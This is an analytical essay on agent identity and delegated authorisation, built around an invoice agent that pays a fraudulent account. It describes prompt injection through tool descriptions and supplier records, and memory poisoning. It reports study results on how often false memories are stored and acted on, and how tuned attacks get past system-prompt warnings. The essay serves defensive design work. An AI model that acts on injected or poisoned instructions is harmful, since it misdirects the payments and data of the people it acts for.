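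Zhou's chain verifiability theorem generalises this. If one agent in a chain has no guarantee of reproducibility, a verifier can't trace any later output through verified steps back to the person who started the chain, even if every later agent replays perfectly. Zhou therefore recommends putting the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain and the least repeatable at the end. Where that isn't possible, a human review, hardware attestation or a second run of the same step can restore the link.

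The argument is sound, but it concerns where an output came from, not whether the output is true. The accounts manager could phone the supplier and confirm the account number without knowing which model wrote the report. The later replays also still have some value, because they show that each agent handled its own input as declared.

### Agents that behave alike

Comparing behaviour, like comparing configuration hashes, can't distinguish two identical copies of the invoice agent, so it can't show which of them paid the wrong account. Replay has the same limit. Alimoğlu says a match shows that an output is consistent with a rerun, but doesn't prove which execution produced it.

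Read literally, the fourth view would make another vendor's agent the same as the company's if it handled invoices in the same way. It would also make the original agent a different agent if it improved by starting to telephone suppliers to confirm new bank details. O'Reilly's article allows for such improvements because it classes some drift as legitimate adaptation, but somebody then has to decide which changes in behaviour are welcome.

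Behaviour is more useful as a condition for keeping access than as a test of identity. It can give the bank a reason to stop an agent whose name, configuration and hardware evidence are all in order. The bank would still need to know whether the company had authorised that agent to make the payment, which it can't learn from the agent's behaviour.

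## Fifth view: the same delegated authority

On the fifth view, the invoice agent at 09:40 is the same agent as at 09:00 if it still acts under the same authority that the accounts manager gave it, even if it has a different model, a reworded prompt and new notes in its memory.

This view is attractive mainly because it makes the question of sameness much less important. Identifiers, hashes, attestation and behavioural tests each miss some changes, but a limit on authority works even if nobody notices a change. Suppose the manager lets the agent make payments until noon, of up to $5,000 each, and only to accounts on a list the company has given the bank. At 09:40 the agent orders a payment to an account that isn't on the list, and the bank refuses. The bank doesn't need to know whether the supplier's note, the summary or the new model caused the mistake. The company can also upgrade the model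 without asking the bank to approve the agent again.

In *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, a June comment on the AIMS draft, Bu similarly argues that even if a prompt injection confuses the part of the agent that plans in natural language, the part that uses the credentials still has a narrower policy to enforce. An attacker can therefore redirect the agent without changing its permissions.

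### Delegating through OAuth

For delegation by a person, Kasselman and colleagues recommend the usual OAuth procedure:

1. The agent sends the manager's browser to an authorisation server, with a request for particular permissions.
2. The manager logs in there, ideally with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and approves the request.
3. The server sends the agent a short code through the browser.
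4. The agent returns the code and proves its own identity with its own credential.
5. The server issues an access token, which the agent presents to the services it uses.

The agent's token can allow far less than the manager could do in person.

The token has separate fields for the parties. The subject is the person or system the agent acts for, and the client is the software that asked for the token. A further field can name an actor, the party making the request.

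The drafts record the agent in different fields. Kasselman and colleagues put its identity in the client field. McGuinness uses that field for the whole agent platform and puts the individual instance in the actor field. If an instance acts for itself and not for a user, it becomes the subject. In McGuinness's example, a user called Alice lets an assistant work on a project tracker. The tracker can then log that Alice updated an issue through a particular instance, and can slow down a runaway instance without affecting the platform's other instances. However, Alice's consent covers the software as a whole. The platform chooses which instance will use her authority, so she has not specifically approved that instance.

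The OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed this difference between software and instance in the joint session Flanagan reported from the IETF's 127th meeting. It had already come up at the OAuth group's June meeting, whose minutes (IETF, 2026) mention an instance identifier separate from a "class identifier", which names the software. The minutes also list seven drafts on delegation and record the question of whether the group should combine them or whether it is "way too early". Anyone building on the fifth view today therefore has to choose among designs that may not last.

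### Three linked tokens

An early proposal kept the user, the agent and the grant in separate tokens. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, built it on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth that lets people log in to one service through another. It uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token describes the person. It is the same token that people already use in everyday logins.
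- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It can contain just an identifier, or add documentation of the agent's capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes. It also sets an expiry time or an address for checking revocation, and can include limits and a summary of the agent's goal.

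A service that trusts the login provider can check that all three belong together. That check confirms that this user authorised this agent, even if the service has dealt with neither before.

Whether the delegation still holds after the agent changes depends on what the company puts in the agent-ID token. If the token contains only an identifier, the provider can replace M1 and the delegation still holds. If it describes the model, the company has to issue a new agent-ID token for the new model. The hash in the delegation token then no longer matches, so the manager has to delegate again. The design can therefore support either the fifth view or something close to the second.

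### From a mission to permissions

A service can enforce only the permissions that somebody has written down. Kasselman and colleagues call an agent's task its mission and note that people typically express it in natural language, such as "Handle this morning's supplier invoices". Before the agent requests a token, somebody has to work out that this mission involves reading the ledger, writing to suppliers and perhaps paying them. The AIMS draft assigns this work to a planning step and leaves the process out of scope.

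Leaving that step out is reasonable for a document about protocols, but the fifth view depends on it. If the agent's own model does the planning, it also drafts its own limits. The authorisation server and the manager can still refuse the request, but a manager who sees a request to read the ledger, send email and make payments may not know whether the task needs all three.

South and colleagues address this problem by distinguishing between limiting an agent's tasks, such as drafting a financial report, and limiting its resources, such as files and databases. Someone can list the resources, and ordinary software can then enforce rules such as making a folder read-only. Open-ended tasks are harder to list. A user could describe them in plain language, but a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and an attacker may trick the model that interprets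 it. South and colleagues conclude that plain-language limits are not reliable enough on their own.

They propose a combination in which the user writes the limits in plain language, a language model converts them into formal rules about resources, and the user corrects and approves the result. In their example, a user allows access to one project's folders but not to the financial folders, and the model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders. They leave open how reliably models can do the translation. They also warn about "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many approval requests grant them without proper review.

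A list of accounts the invoice agent may pay is a limit on resources, and the bank can enforce it exactly. The instruction "Pay only what we really owe" is a limit on the task. It is closer to what the manager wants, but no list of resources fully expresses it.

### A sub-agent with one supplier to check

If the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to check the supplier and hands over its own token, the sub-agent gets every permission in that token, including any permission to pay. OAuth's token exchange avoids this. In McGuinness's version, the platform gives the sub-agent its own key and a signed statement of its identity. The sub-agent sends this statement to the authorisation server together with the invoice agent's token. If its policy allows the exchange, the server issues a new token with fewer permissions.

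| Field | Invoice agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Accounts manager | Accounts manager |
| Client | The invoice software | The invoice software |
| Actor | Instance A | Instance B, acting for instance A |
| Permissions | Read ledger, send email, pay listed accounts | Read one supplier's record |
| Valid until | 10:00 | 09:30 |

The sub-agent can look up only this supplier, and it cannot pay anyone. If the supplier's record contained a hidden instruction to send money, the sub-agent might try to follow it, but the bank would refuse. McGuinness's draft doesn't define fine-grained permissions, so limiting access to one supplier requires another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests.

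The actor field is nested, so the entry for instance B contains the entry for instance A, and a further sub-agent would add another layer. An agent's entry stays in every later token, so it can't hide its part in the work by starting sub-agents. This holds only where the authorisation servers follow the draft. If the sub-agent runs on another company's platform, the record depends on what the two companies have agreed.

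Narrow permissions also don't make the sub-agent harmless, because the invoice agent may send the money on the strength of a careless report.

### Permissions that only shrink

Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server for every new sub-agent. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes a token that agents can pass on without that call. AIP stands for Agent Identity Protocol, and it calls the token an invocation-bound capability token. For work that passes through several agents, the token consists of signed blocks, and each agent adds a block to the end:

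1. The company signs the first block. It sets the permissions, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and the number of times agents may pass the authority on, which is three by default.
2. The invoice agent adds a block for the sub-agent. It names both agents, lists the reduced permissions and gives a reason for the delegation.
3. The sub-agent presents the whole token to a tool server. The server checks every signature and confirms that the request is within the limits of every block.
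4. When the work is finished, the sub-agent can add a final block with a hash of its result and the cost.

If the invoice agent tries to give the sub-agent a permission that the first block doesn't contain, the check at step 3 fails. The sub-agent doesn't need to be registered, because the invoice agent generates a key pair for it and the public key serves as its identifier. Its token typically expires within minutes. The final block proves which agent reported the result, but it doesn't prove that the result is true unless somebody else checks it and adds a signature.

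Prakash measured the cost of these checks on one Apple laptop chip, with reference software in the programming languages Rust and Python:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Verify a simple token, without a chain | 0.049 milliseconds in Rust, 0.189 in Python |
| Verify a chain of five delegations | 0.745 milliseconds in Rust, 0.447 in Python |
| Size of a chain of five delegations | About 2.4 kilobytes in Rust, 2.2 in Python |
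| Tool call over a local connection | 0.301 milliseconds without a token, 0.523 with a simple token, 0.481 with a chain |
| One agent delegating to another, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749, averaged over ten runs |

The checks clearly add little overhead, but the security test is less informative than it looks. Prakash reports that the protocol rejected all 600 attempted attacks, but these were six kinds of attack repeated 100 times each. A signature check normally produces the same result every time, so the repetitions add little. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. The two they missed, a delegation beyond the permitted number and a delegation with a blank reason, break rules that ordinary tokens don't have. An agent could also easily satisfy the rule about reasons by writing "work" every time.

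A more serious gap is that the spending ceiling applies to each token separately, and the server doesn't add up what agents have already spent. Suppose the company gives the invoice agent a ceiling of $5,000, and the agent starts ten sub-agents with $5,000 each. No block exceeds the one before it, so "permissions can only shrink" is true along each branch. It isn't true of the branches taken together, because the sub-agents could spend $50,000 in total. Prakash leaves the total to the software that runs the agents.

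It is debatable whether agents need a new kind of token. The IDPro article criticises proposals for agent identity for repeatedly reinventing token formats. Prakash replies, in effect, that a holder can't narrow an ordinary signed token without going back to the server, and that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. The claim about token exchange is too strong, because nested actors can record the chain, as McGuinness's example shows. Prakash is right about narrowing, but the time saved may not matter much. In Prakash's test the two model calls took about 2.7 seconds, so one more request to a server would be hard to notice. The protocol seems more useful when agents belong to companies that share no authorisation server. But the company gives up some control, because no server can refuse a new sub-agent when the invoice agent creates it.

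### Zhou's certificate tree

Zhou's capability-bound certificates form a tree, with the company's root certificate at the top, the invoice agent's certificate below it, and any sub-agents' certificates below that. Here too, limits can't loosen from one level to the next. The depth allowance, which is the number of further levels an agent may create, must fall at each level.

Suppose the company gives the invoice agent an allowance of 1. The agent can certify the checking sub-agent, whose allowance is then 0, so the sub-agent can't certify anyone. The allowance limits only how long a branch can get, so an agent with an allowance of 1 could still start a hundred sub-agents side by side.

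The tool hash makes a sub-agent lose its access when it gains a tool, even if it would have used the tool within its limits. Prakash's tokens set limits without describing the agent's configuration, so they fit the fifth view more closely. Zhou's tree is stricter and probably safer for payments, but it again requires approval for harmless updates.

### What to call the sub-agent

The platform also has to decide which identifier the sub-agent presents to the services it uses. The platform can reuse the invoice agent's identifier, derive a new one from it, or issue an unrelated one.

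| Sub-agent's identifier | What the service sees | What it can permit | What its log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused: finance/invoice-agent | Only the invoice agent | The same for both, unless the sub-agent's token has narrower limits | One agent making every request |
| Derived: finance/invoice-agent/check-1 | A sub-agent, with its parent's name | Different things for each, but a rule for all names under finance/invoice-agent covers both | Separate entries that are easy to group by parent |
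| Fresh: an unrelated value | An unfamiliar agent | Nothing under the parent's rules, so permission must come from the token or a new rule | Separate entries, with no link to the parent unless the token records it |

Reusing the identifier takes the least work, and narrow tokens can still prevent the sub-agent from paying. But if someone later finds that one of the agents read the wrong supplier's record, the log won't show which one.

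Derived names are convenient for people reading a log, but they can give sub-agents unintended permissions. If the bank wrote a rule allowing payments by everything under finance/invoice-agent before any sub-agents existed, the rule would also let the checking sub-agent pay. Carleton's ban on matching patterns in identifiers prevents this, but it also removes most of the reason for deriving them.

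A fresh identifier with the parent recorded in the token is the best of the three for most purposes. The service can tell the two agents apart, no old rule applies by accident, and the link between them comes from a signed record, not the spelling of a name. McGuinness's draft works this way. It also forbids deriving the identifier from the agent's key, so an agent that moves to another machine and gets a new key keeps its history. In Prakash's protocol, a short-lived sub-agent's key is its identifier, so a new key means a new agent, though this matters little when the sub-agent lasts five minutes.

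A full record of the chain reduces privacy. Flanagan compares knowing that somebody visited several airline websites with knowing that they asked an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A chain that records the user, each agent and the reason for each delegation could reveal all of this to every service along the way. The bank has good reason to want the chain behind a payment, but a public register of companies needs hardly any of it to confirm whether a supplier exists. McGuinness recommends that an instance's identifier last only as long as its task or session, so that services can't build up long histories.

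### Fixing the details of one payment

An access token usually works for many operations. When the invoice agent sends a payment order, several programs inside the bank may handle it. If each passed the agent's access token to the next, an attacker who found the token in a log file could use it to order another payment or raise the amount.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token as soon as the request arrives. The bank's issuer adds details of the request, such as the amount, the caller's network address and a unique transaction number, and signs the result. The programs inside the bank then pass on only this token, which is valid for a short time and for one transaction. An attacker who steals it can't use it for a second payment, or change $1,840 to $18,400 in the first.

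This is the narrowest form of authority, since it permits only one payment. But it protects the payment details as they were when the bank received them. If the invoice agent has already put the wrong account number in its order, the transaction token can keep that number unchanged until the money leaves.

### Inside the limits

Suppose the manager's grant had no list of accounts and allowed payments of up to $5,000 to suppliers. The agent orders a payment of $1,840 to the account in the false note. The manager did delegate the authority, the token is genuine and the amount is within the limit, so the bank pays. McGuinness and Prakash say that their designs don't prevent this kind of misuse. Authority limits the harm an agent can do, but which permitted action it chooses still depends on its model, prompt and memory, which the bank should ignore under the fifth view.

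In McGuinness's own example, a project tracker lets an agent change issues only if its model is at least version 7, and an agent with an older model can only read. The rule is sensible, but it makes the agent's permissions depend on its configuration. A service that has to allow wide discretion will probably want to know who or what is exercising it.

A stricter grant would help, but somebody has to think of the right restriction in advance. The list of approved accounts would have stopped the wrong payment. It would also stop correct payments whenever a supplier really changed banks, so the agent would need a way to get the list updated. The company could let the agent update the list, but then a false note could lead the agent to add a false account.

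A better option is to ask the manager about each new account. Under the AIMS draft, an authorisation server can send a request for approval to the manager's phone. Clicking "yes" in the agent's own window isn't enough unless it leads to a grant from the server. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol they suggest for this doesn't fit well with approvals in the middle of a task, and that more design work may be needed. The approval also protects against fraud only if the manager checks the account properly. Phoning the supplier would expose the fraud, but a manager with twenty such requests to handle in a morning may miss it.

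The service also has to establish that the right agent is using the authority. Some tokens work for anyone who holds them. Prakash acknowledges that a thief can replay one of the new tokens until it expires, unless the connection provides separate protection. McGuinness ties each token to a key, and the agent must prove that it has the key when it makes a request. The authorisation server therefore has to identify the instance before it issues the token. According to the IETF notes of the WIMSE group's June meeting, Kasselman made the general point that identity has to be solved before anyone can reason about authorisation. Even then, the limits work only if services check them. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, none of which had any authentication.

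The fifth view also leads to odd answers to the question it set aside. If the platform replaced the invoice agent at 09:20 with another vendor's program and gave it the same key and token, the authority would be unchanged, so the new program would count as the same agent. If the grant expired at 09:30 and the manager renewed it a minute later, an unchanged agent would count as a new one. Authority can pass from one holder to another, so it doesn't identify its holder.

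People often delegate because they trust a particular agent, and the manager who approved an agent running M1 might not have given the same authority to its replacement. Narrow limits on that authority make such a change less dangerous, but the company still has to decide which changes are serious enough to need the manager's approval again.

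## Which changes should require new credentials

Any workable rule has to let some changes pass without new credentials. The invoice agent changed six times in forty minutes, so under the simplest rule, which requires new credentials after every change, the accounts manager would do little except approve the agent. The proposals differ on which changes should pass.

### What is possible and what is chosen

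Zhou requires new authorisation when an agent's capabilities (its model, tools or permissions) change, but not when its context (its memory or conversation) does. This is because capabilities determine which actions are possible, while context only affects which of them the agent chooses. The rule is also practical, because capabilities change much less often than context.

The model, though, receives both instructions and tool definitions as text. The email tool's new description, for example, is part of a tool definition and adds no power, but the model reads it much as it reads an instruction. A malicious description could include an instruction to copy a stranger into every message, which the agent was already able to do.

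Memory is harder for Zhou's rule to handle, since it can change an agent's behaviour even when its tools stay the same. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this on an agent running GPT-4.1 mini. The agent began with a self-description that favoured careful, qualified answers. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive action, let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed, and then restored the original description. Another model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks, one of them about a suspicious payment. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and the new memories, and 5.4 after the original description was restored. The share of the shift that remained was (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

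The experiment was very small. The memories also recorded that users liked speed, so they might have had the same effect on an agent whose self-description had never changed. That hardly matters for the dispute with Zhou, because the memories changed how the agent acted even though the model was the same throughout and the original description had been restored.

Tallam also proposes a score for how hard each part of an agent is to govern. The score rises if the part changes quickly and strongly affects later behaviour, and falls if people can easily observe and reverse the changes. With Tallam's illustrative values, memory scores 0.61 and the self-description, which anyone can read and restore, scores 0.02. Nobody measured the input values, so this ranking supports Tallam's argument but isn't an empirical finding.

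Tallam is probably right that memory needs close watching, but that doesn't mean an agent should need new credentials after every new note. Re-approval works best for changes that a reviewer can judge from the change itself. If an agent requests a payment tool, for example, the reviewer can ask whether the job involves making payments. A reviewer who saw the supplier's note would have found a polite message with a new account number, and could have tested it only by phoning the supplier. The account number should therefore be checked as part of the payment process.

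### Looser and stricter rules

A looser rule requires re-attestation, meaning fresh proof of what the agent is, after any material change to the agent or its model. The model's developer, which knows when the model changes, is responsible for announcing changes such as fine-tuning (further training) or a capability upgrade. The company that runs the agent then renews the agent's credentials. But "material" has no fixed meaning, so two careful companies could treat the same reworded prompt differently.

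*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list, based on a review of 89 sources. Changes that trigger revocation include a change of prompt or model, the removal of a tool, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text in the agent's memory. The paper calls for a new approval or adjusted permissions when a tool is added, a tool's inputs change, or the agent delegates to a sub-agent.

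Some of the triggers on this list are puzzling. An agent that loses a tool can do less than before, so it makes sense to withdraw its permission for that tool, but there is little reason to stop the agent. Memory poisoning is also unlike the other triggers, because software can report that a tool list has changed, but somebody has to work out that a note is false, and the money may be gone by then.

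Instead of using the list, a developer who writes as mdproctor asks whether the agent should have to earn its reputation again. The developer names agents by model family, role and version, as in "claude:tarkus-reviewer@v1". An agent keeps its version when somebody tunes its prompt or updates its memory. It gets a new version, and its trust score resets to 0.5, if it takes on a different role, gains authority over new decisions or works under much looser limits. The developer considered carrying over part of the old score but found no objective way to decide how much. This test suits a reputation system but is riskier for payments, because a long series of small prompt edits might never lead anyone to apply it.

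| Change to the invoice agent | Zhou | Material change | Surapani and colleagues | mdproctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New description of the email tool | Only if other hashed details change | Probably not | Probably | No |
| 2. Payment tool added | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as new decision authority |
| 3. Supplier's note stored in memory | No | No | Only once somebody recognises it as poisoning | No |
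| 4. Older context replaced by a summary | No | No | No | No |
| 5. Sub-agent started | For the sub-agent only | Unclear | Yes | Probably not |
| 6. New model under the old name | Yes, if somebody detects it | Yes, if the provider announces it | Yes, if somebody detects it | Probably not within one model family |

Every rule would have required a decision about the payment tool, although the manager might well have approved it. None of the rules covers the summary, which may have contributed to the wrong payment. The sub-agent is less of a problem than it appears in the table. A separate approval adds little if the sub-agent's token carries only some of the permissions its parent already had.

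### How often tools, prompts and models change

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that each release of five coding agents sent to its model. They compared 1,867 pairs of consecutive releases, ignoring details such as dates and version numbers, and found that the instructions or tools had changed in 544 of them, or 29%. Most edits were small, with medians between 0.6% and 2.0% of the request. In one Claude Code release, a single search tool replaced 18 tool definitions, and the next release restored them a day later. A rule requiring approval for any change to instructions or tools would have applied each time.

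Instructions that developers write for their own projects seem to change less. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 155 instruction files for coding agents and found that half had never changed and 23% had changed once. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that when maintainers do keep editing such files, they work in short bursts days apart and mostly add text.

The evidence for outside tools is less direct, because the public registry of Model Context Protocol servers doesn't store tool definitions. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected 72,606 version records from the registry and compared the descriptions, software packages and network addresses that the servers advertise. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed something, and 40.6% had made silent changes, such as a rewritten description under the same identifiers.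 Kraishan also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host and kept their name.

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the same registry for 89 days. A median of 1.47% of listings changed per day. If each change had affected a different server, about 36% would have changed within 30 days, but the measured share was 11.9% because the same few servers changed repeatedly. Among servers that Bharti could follow for long enough, three-quarters never changed. A company could therefore avoid many approvals by choosing stable suppliers.

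Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *MCPEvol-Bench* that, across the version histories of 515 servers, 54.6% of the initial tools had been modified or withdrawn by the latest version. When they tested 12 models on servers with simulated updates, adding or modifying tools made the agents perform worse, and GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7%. Removing redundant tools had a negligible effect, which is evidence against treating a tool's removal as a reason to stop an agent.

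Some changes do not appear in a definition. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of 59 real tools changed their responses to the same test inputs over eleven weeks, even though the researchers had fixed the software versions.

Hosted models are harder to observe. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models. They sent each one the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely beginnings of a reply. A sudden shift in these probabilities suggested a change. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, with none at OpenAI. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and two providers declined to give details. A model's name doesn't fully describe it either. *Behavioral Fingerprints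 for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports large differences in stability between providers that offer nominally the same model.

### Approvals per day

These rates allow a rough estimate for a strict rule that covers prompts, tools and models but not memory. The release histories that Paixão and colleagues studied total about 75 months, or 2,280 days, so 544 changes come to 0.24 per agent per day.

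| Source of change | Assumptions | Approvals per agent per day |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and built-in tools | The agent changes as often as a coding agent, and the company installs every release | 0.24 |
| Outside tool servers | Five servers, whose tool lists change as often as registry listings | 0.07 |
| Hosted model | One endpoint, and somebody detects every change | 0.002 |
| Total | | 0.31 |

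That is about one approval per agent every three days. A company with 100 differently configured agents would need 31 approvals a day, which would take about five hours at ten minutes each. If all 100 agents shared one configuration, a single approval could cover them all.

The figure in the first row is probably too high for an invoice agent, because coding agents are changing unusually fast and OpenCode accounts for almost half of the releases. The second figure could be too high or too low, because nobody has published daily figures for live tool lists. In Zhou's example, ten tools that are each updated weekly require 1.4 approvals a day for tools alone, far more than the rate implied by the registry data.

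The estimate also excludes changes that agents make to their own memory during a task. If each of the 100 agents stored 20 notes a day and every note needed approval, the company would have 2,000 more requests a day. Exempting memory from approval keeps the workload manageable, even if one rejects Zhou's reason for the exemption.

### Approval fatigue

There is some evidence for the "prompt fatigue" that South and colleagues warn about. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for permission, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the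 Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval is poor evidence of growing trust because it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

These studies all concern prompts that interrupt people in the middle of other work. They did not measure how well someone would do if reviewing 31 configuration changes a day were part of their job. The evidence does make 2,000 memory approvals a day look pointless. It also suggests that a request should show the reviewer the old and new text and any power the agent would gain, because a message saying only that a hash has changed would be even less informative than a raw command.

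Another way to reduce the load is to screen changes by risk and send only the serious ones to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways of approving agents' actions and describes this as the only one that promises both low fatigue and high security. As of May, the paper had found no product that used this approach.

### Substantial modification in EU law

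The EU AI Act already specifies when a changed high-risk AI system needs a new review. The provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

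An amendment this July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Paying suppliers is not a listed use, so the invoice agent would probably fall outside these duties, but the test is still useful.

The Act's test depends on the effect of a change, whichever part of the system has changed. Adding the payment tool would change the purpose of an agent that the provider had assessed only for reading ledgers and writing emails. If the first assessment had covered payments, adding the tool might not require a new one. Replacing M1 would require a new assessment only if the provider hadn't planned for the replacement and it affected compliance, which somebody would have to test. The exception for learning might cover ordinary notes in memory, though it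 isn't obvious that storing a note is "learning" in the Act's sense.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical devices that use AI in advance. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules and may need a new review.

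The FDA therefore reviews the range of changes and the tests once, instead of every update. A plan for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Change | Goes ahead automatically if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt or tool description | Tools, inputs and permissions stay the same, and the agent passes a fraud test | A person reviews the wording |
| New version of an existing tool | Its responses to stored test inputs still match | A person reviews the tool |
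| New model | The agent passes the fraud test | The agent loses its permission to pay |
| New tool that moves money, or a higher payment limit | Never | The accounts manager decides |

The fraud test could consist of 300 invoices with false bank details. If an agent resists all 300, we can be 95% confident that it would fall for fewer than 1% of similar frauds, by the same reasoning as Zhou's bound on replay checks. The result would be weak evidence of how the agent would handle a new kind of fraud.

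Chen and colleagues provide a method for the second row. When the company approves a tool, it stores the tool's responses to a set of test inputs. Later it sends the tool a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the new responses with the stored ones, ignoring details such as timestamps. In their trial with an agent, this reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 of 16 to 9. Two altered tools always passed because none of the stored inputs triggered the difference. The method also can't detect a tool that gives the right answer while secretly copying the data elsewhere. Testing a payment tool this way would need a mode in which no money moves.

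This is safer than accepting a range of version numbers, because a malicious update has to pass a test. Some evidence also suggests that people are willing to set ranges. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" applied only within a stated boundary, such as one project's folder. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. The test covered single actions, so it is only indirect evidence for approving changes to an agent.

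The comparison with medical devices is weakest on control over updates. A device maker decides when to release an update and can test it first, but the company can't test a replacement for M1 in advance if a provider makes the change in the middle of a task. The company would have to contract for fixed model versions, or suspend payments whenever it detects a change and run the test then.

Small changes can also add up. Tallam warns of updates that each look reasonable but together produce behaviour nobody authorised. Each test should therefore compare the agent with the originally approved version, not the previous one. It should also cover the whole agent, because a tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email can together leak the records. Surapani and colleagues say that limiting such combined effects is one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

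With those precautions, ranges approved in advance look workable for prompts, tool versions and planned model upgrades. New powers still need a person.

### What would settle where to draw the line

Reviewing a kind of change is worthwhile if the losses it prevents exceed its cost. Let p be the share of such changes that would cause a loss, q the share of harmful ones that a reviewer catches, L the size of the loss and c the cost of a review. The condition is

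p × q × L > c.

Suppose a review costs $10, reviewers catch half of the harmful changes, and a harmful change leads to one wrong payment of $1,840. Then a review is worth its cost only if p, the probability that the change is harmful, exceeds 10 / (0.5 × 1,840), or about 1.1%. Perhaps 2% of new payment tools and 0.01% of reworded descriptions would lead to such a loss. These rates are guesses, because the available studies measure how often changes occur but rarely how much harm follows.

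To estimate p, researchers could start many copies of the invoice agent, make one of the six changes to each, give them all the same invoices, and compare the number of wrong payments with that of unchanged copies. To measure q, they could give reviewers 5, 30 or 100 requests a day with a few harmful changes among them. Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of the harmful changes as the number of requests rises. If so, adding a trigger to the list makes every other trigger less useful.

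Estimating the burden of requiring new credentials also takes better records. Somebody would have to save live tool lists at regular intervals, and model providers would have to publish dated notices of their changes. If the experiments showed that notes in memory cause most of the wrong payments, the company should have its reviewers check new bank details before they spend any time on reworded tool descriptions.

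## What a valid credential shows about a manipulated agent

At 09:40 the invoice agent can present a valid certificate, an approved configuration and fresh hardware evidence, and still pay the wrong account because its memory contains false bank details.

*AI Identity*, a survey from April, calls this problem the "semantic intent gap". A correct signature or proof shows that some data matches other data, but it doesn't show that the agent is doing what its principal wants. Protected hardware can prove which code somebody loaded, but it runs a hijacked agent the same way as any other. A zero-knowledge proof has the same weakness, because an agent under an attacker's control can still correctly prove that it has permission to read a database while stealing data from it.

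The survey separates the problem of verifying an agent's intent from the narrower problem of detecting when an outsider's text takes control of the agent in the middle of a task. An identity system might be able to detect the takeover even if nobody can verify intent. Current systems don't, so nothing prompts the issuer to withdraw its trust.

### How often poisoned memory works

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how often memory poisoning succeeds with six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are their results for false memories meant to change an agent's actions:

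| Stage | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| The false memory is stored, when the model manages its own memory | 6.5% to 97.0% |
| The false memory is stored, when a separate program manages it | 5.5% to 82.5% |
| A later task on a related subject brings it back | 94% to 98% |
| The agent acts on it once it is back | 60% to 89% |
| Whole attack, related task | 3% to 66% |
| Whole attack, unrelated task | 0% to 5% |

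The models differed most in how often they stored false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored them far less often than the others, but it still acted on a false memory in 60% of related tasks once the memory was in its context. The low rates for unrelated tasks are little reassurance about the invoice agent, because a note about bank details matters only when the agent is about to pay.

Adding warnings to the system prompt helped some models much more than others. With the best set of warnings, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% of false memories about a user's preferences and beliefs, but this rose to 64.6% after the researchers adapted the attack to the warnings.

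In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied how long the effect lasts. They put poisoned text into a single tool result and followed the agent through later sessions with each of five memory systems. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tuned the text to each system, the range rose to 30.1% to 71.0%.

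In longer runs of up to 60 sessions, the tuned attack weakened over time against four of the five systems. Against the fifth, Letta, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. But when the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the attack affected no tasks in Letta and at most 5.3% in any other system. Tests that start with an empty memory may therefore overstate the danger to an agent with a long history.

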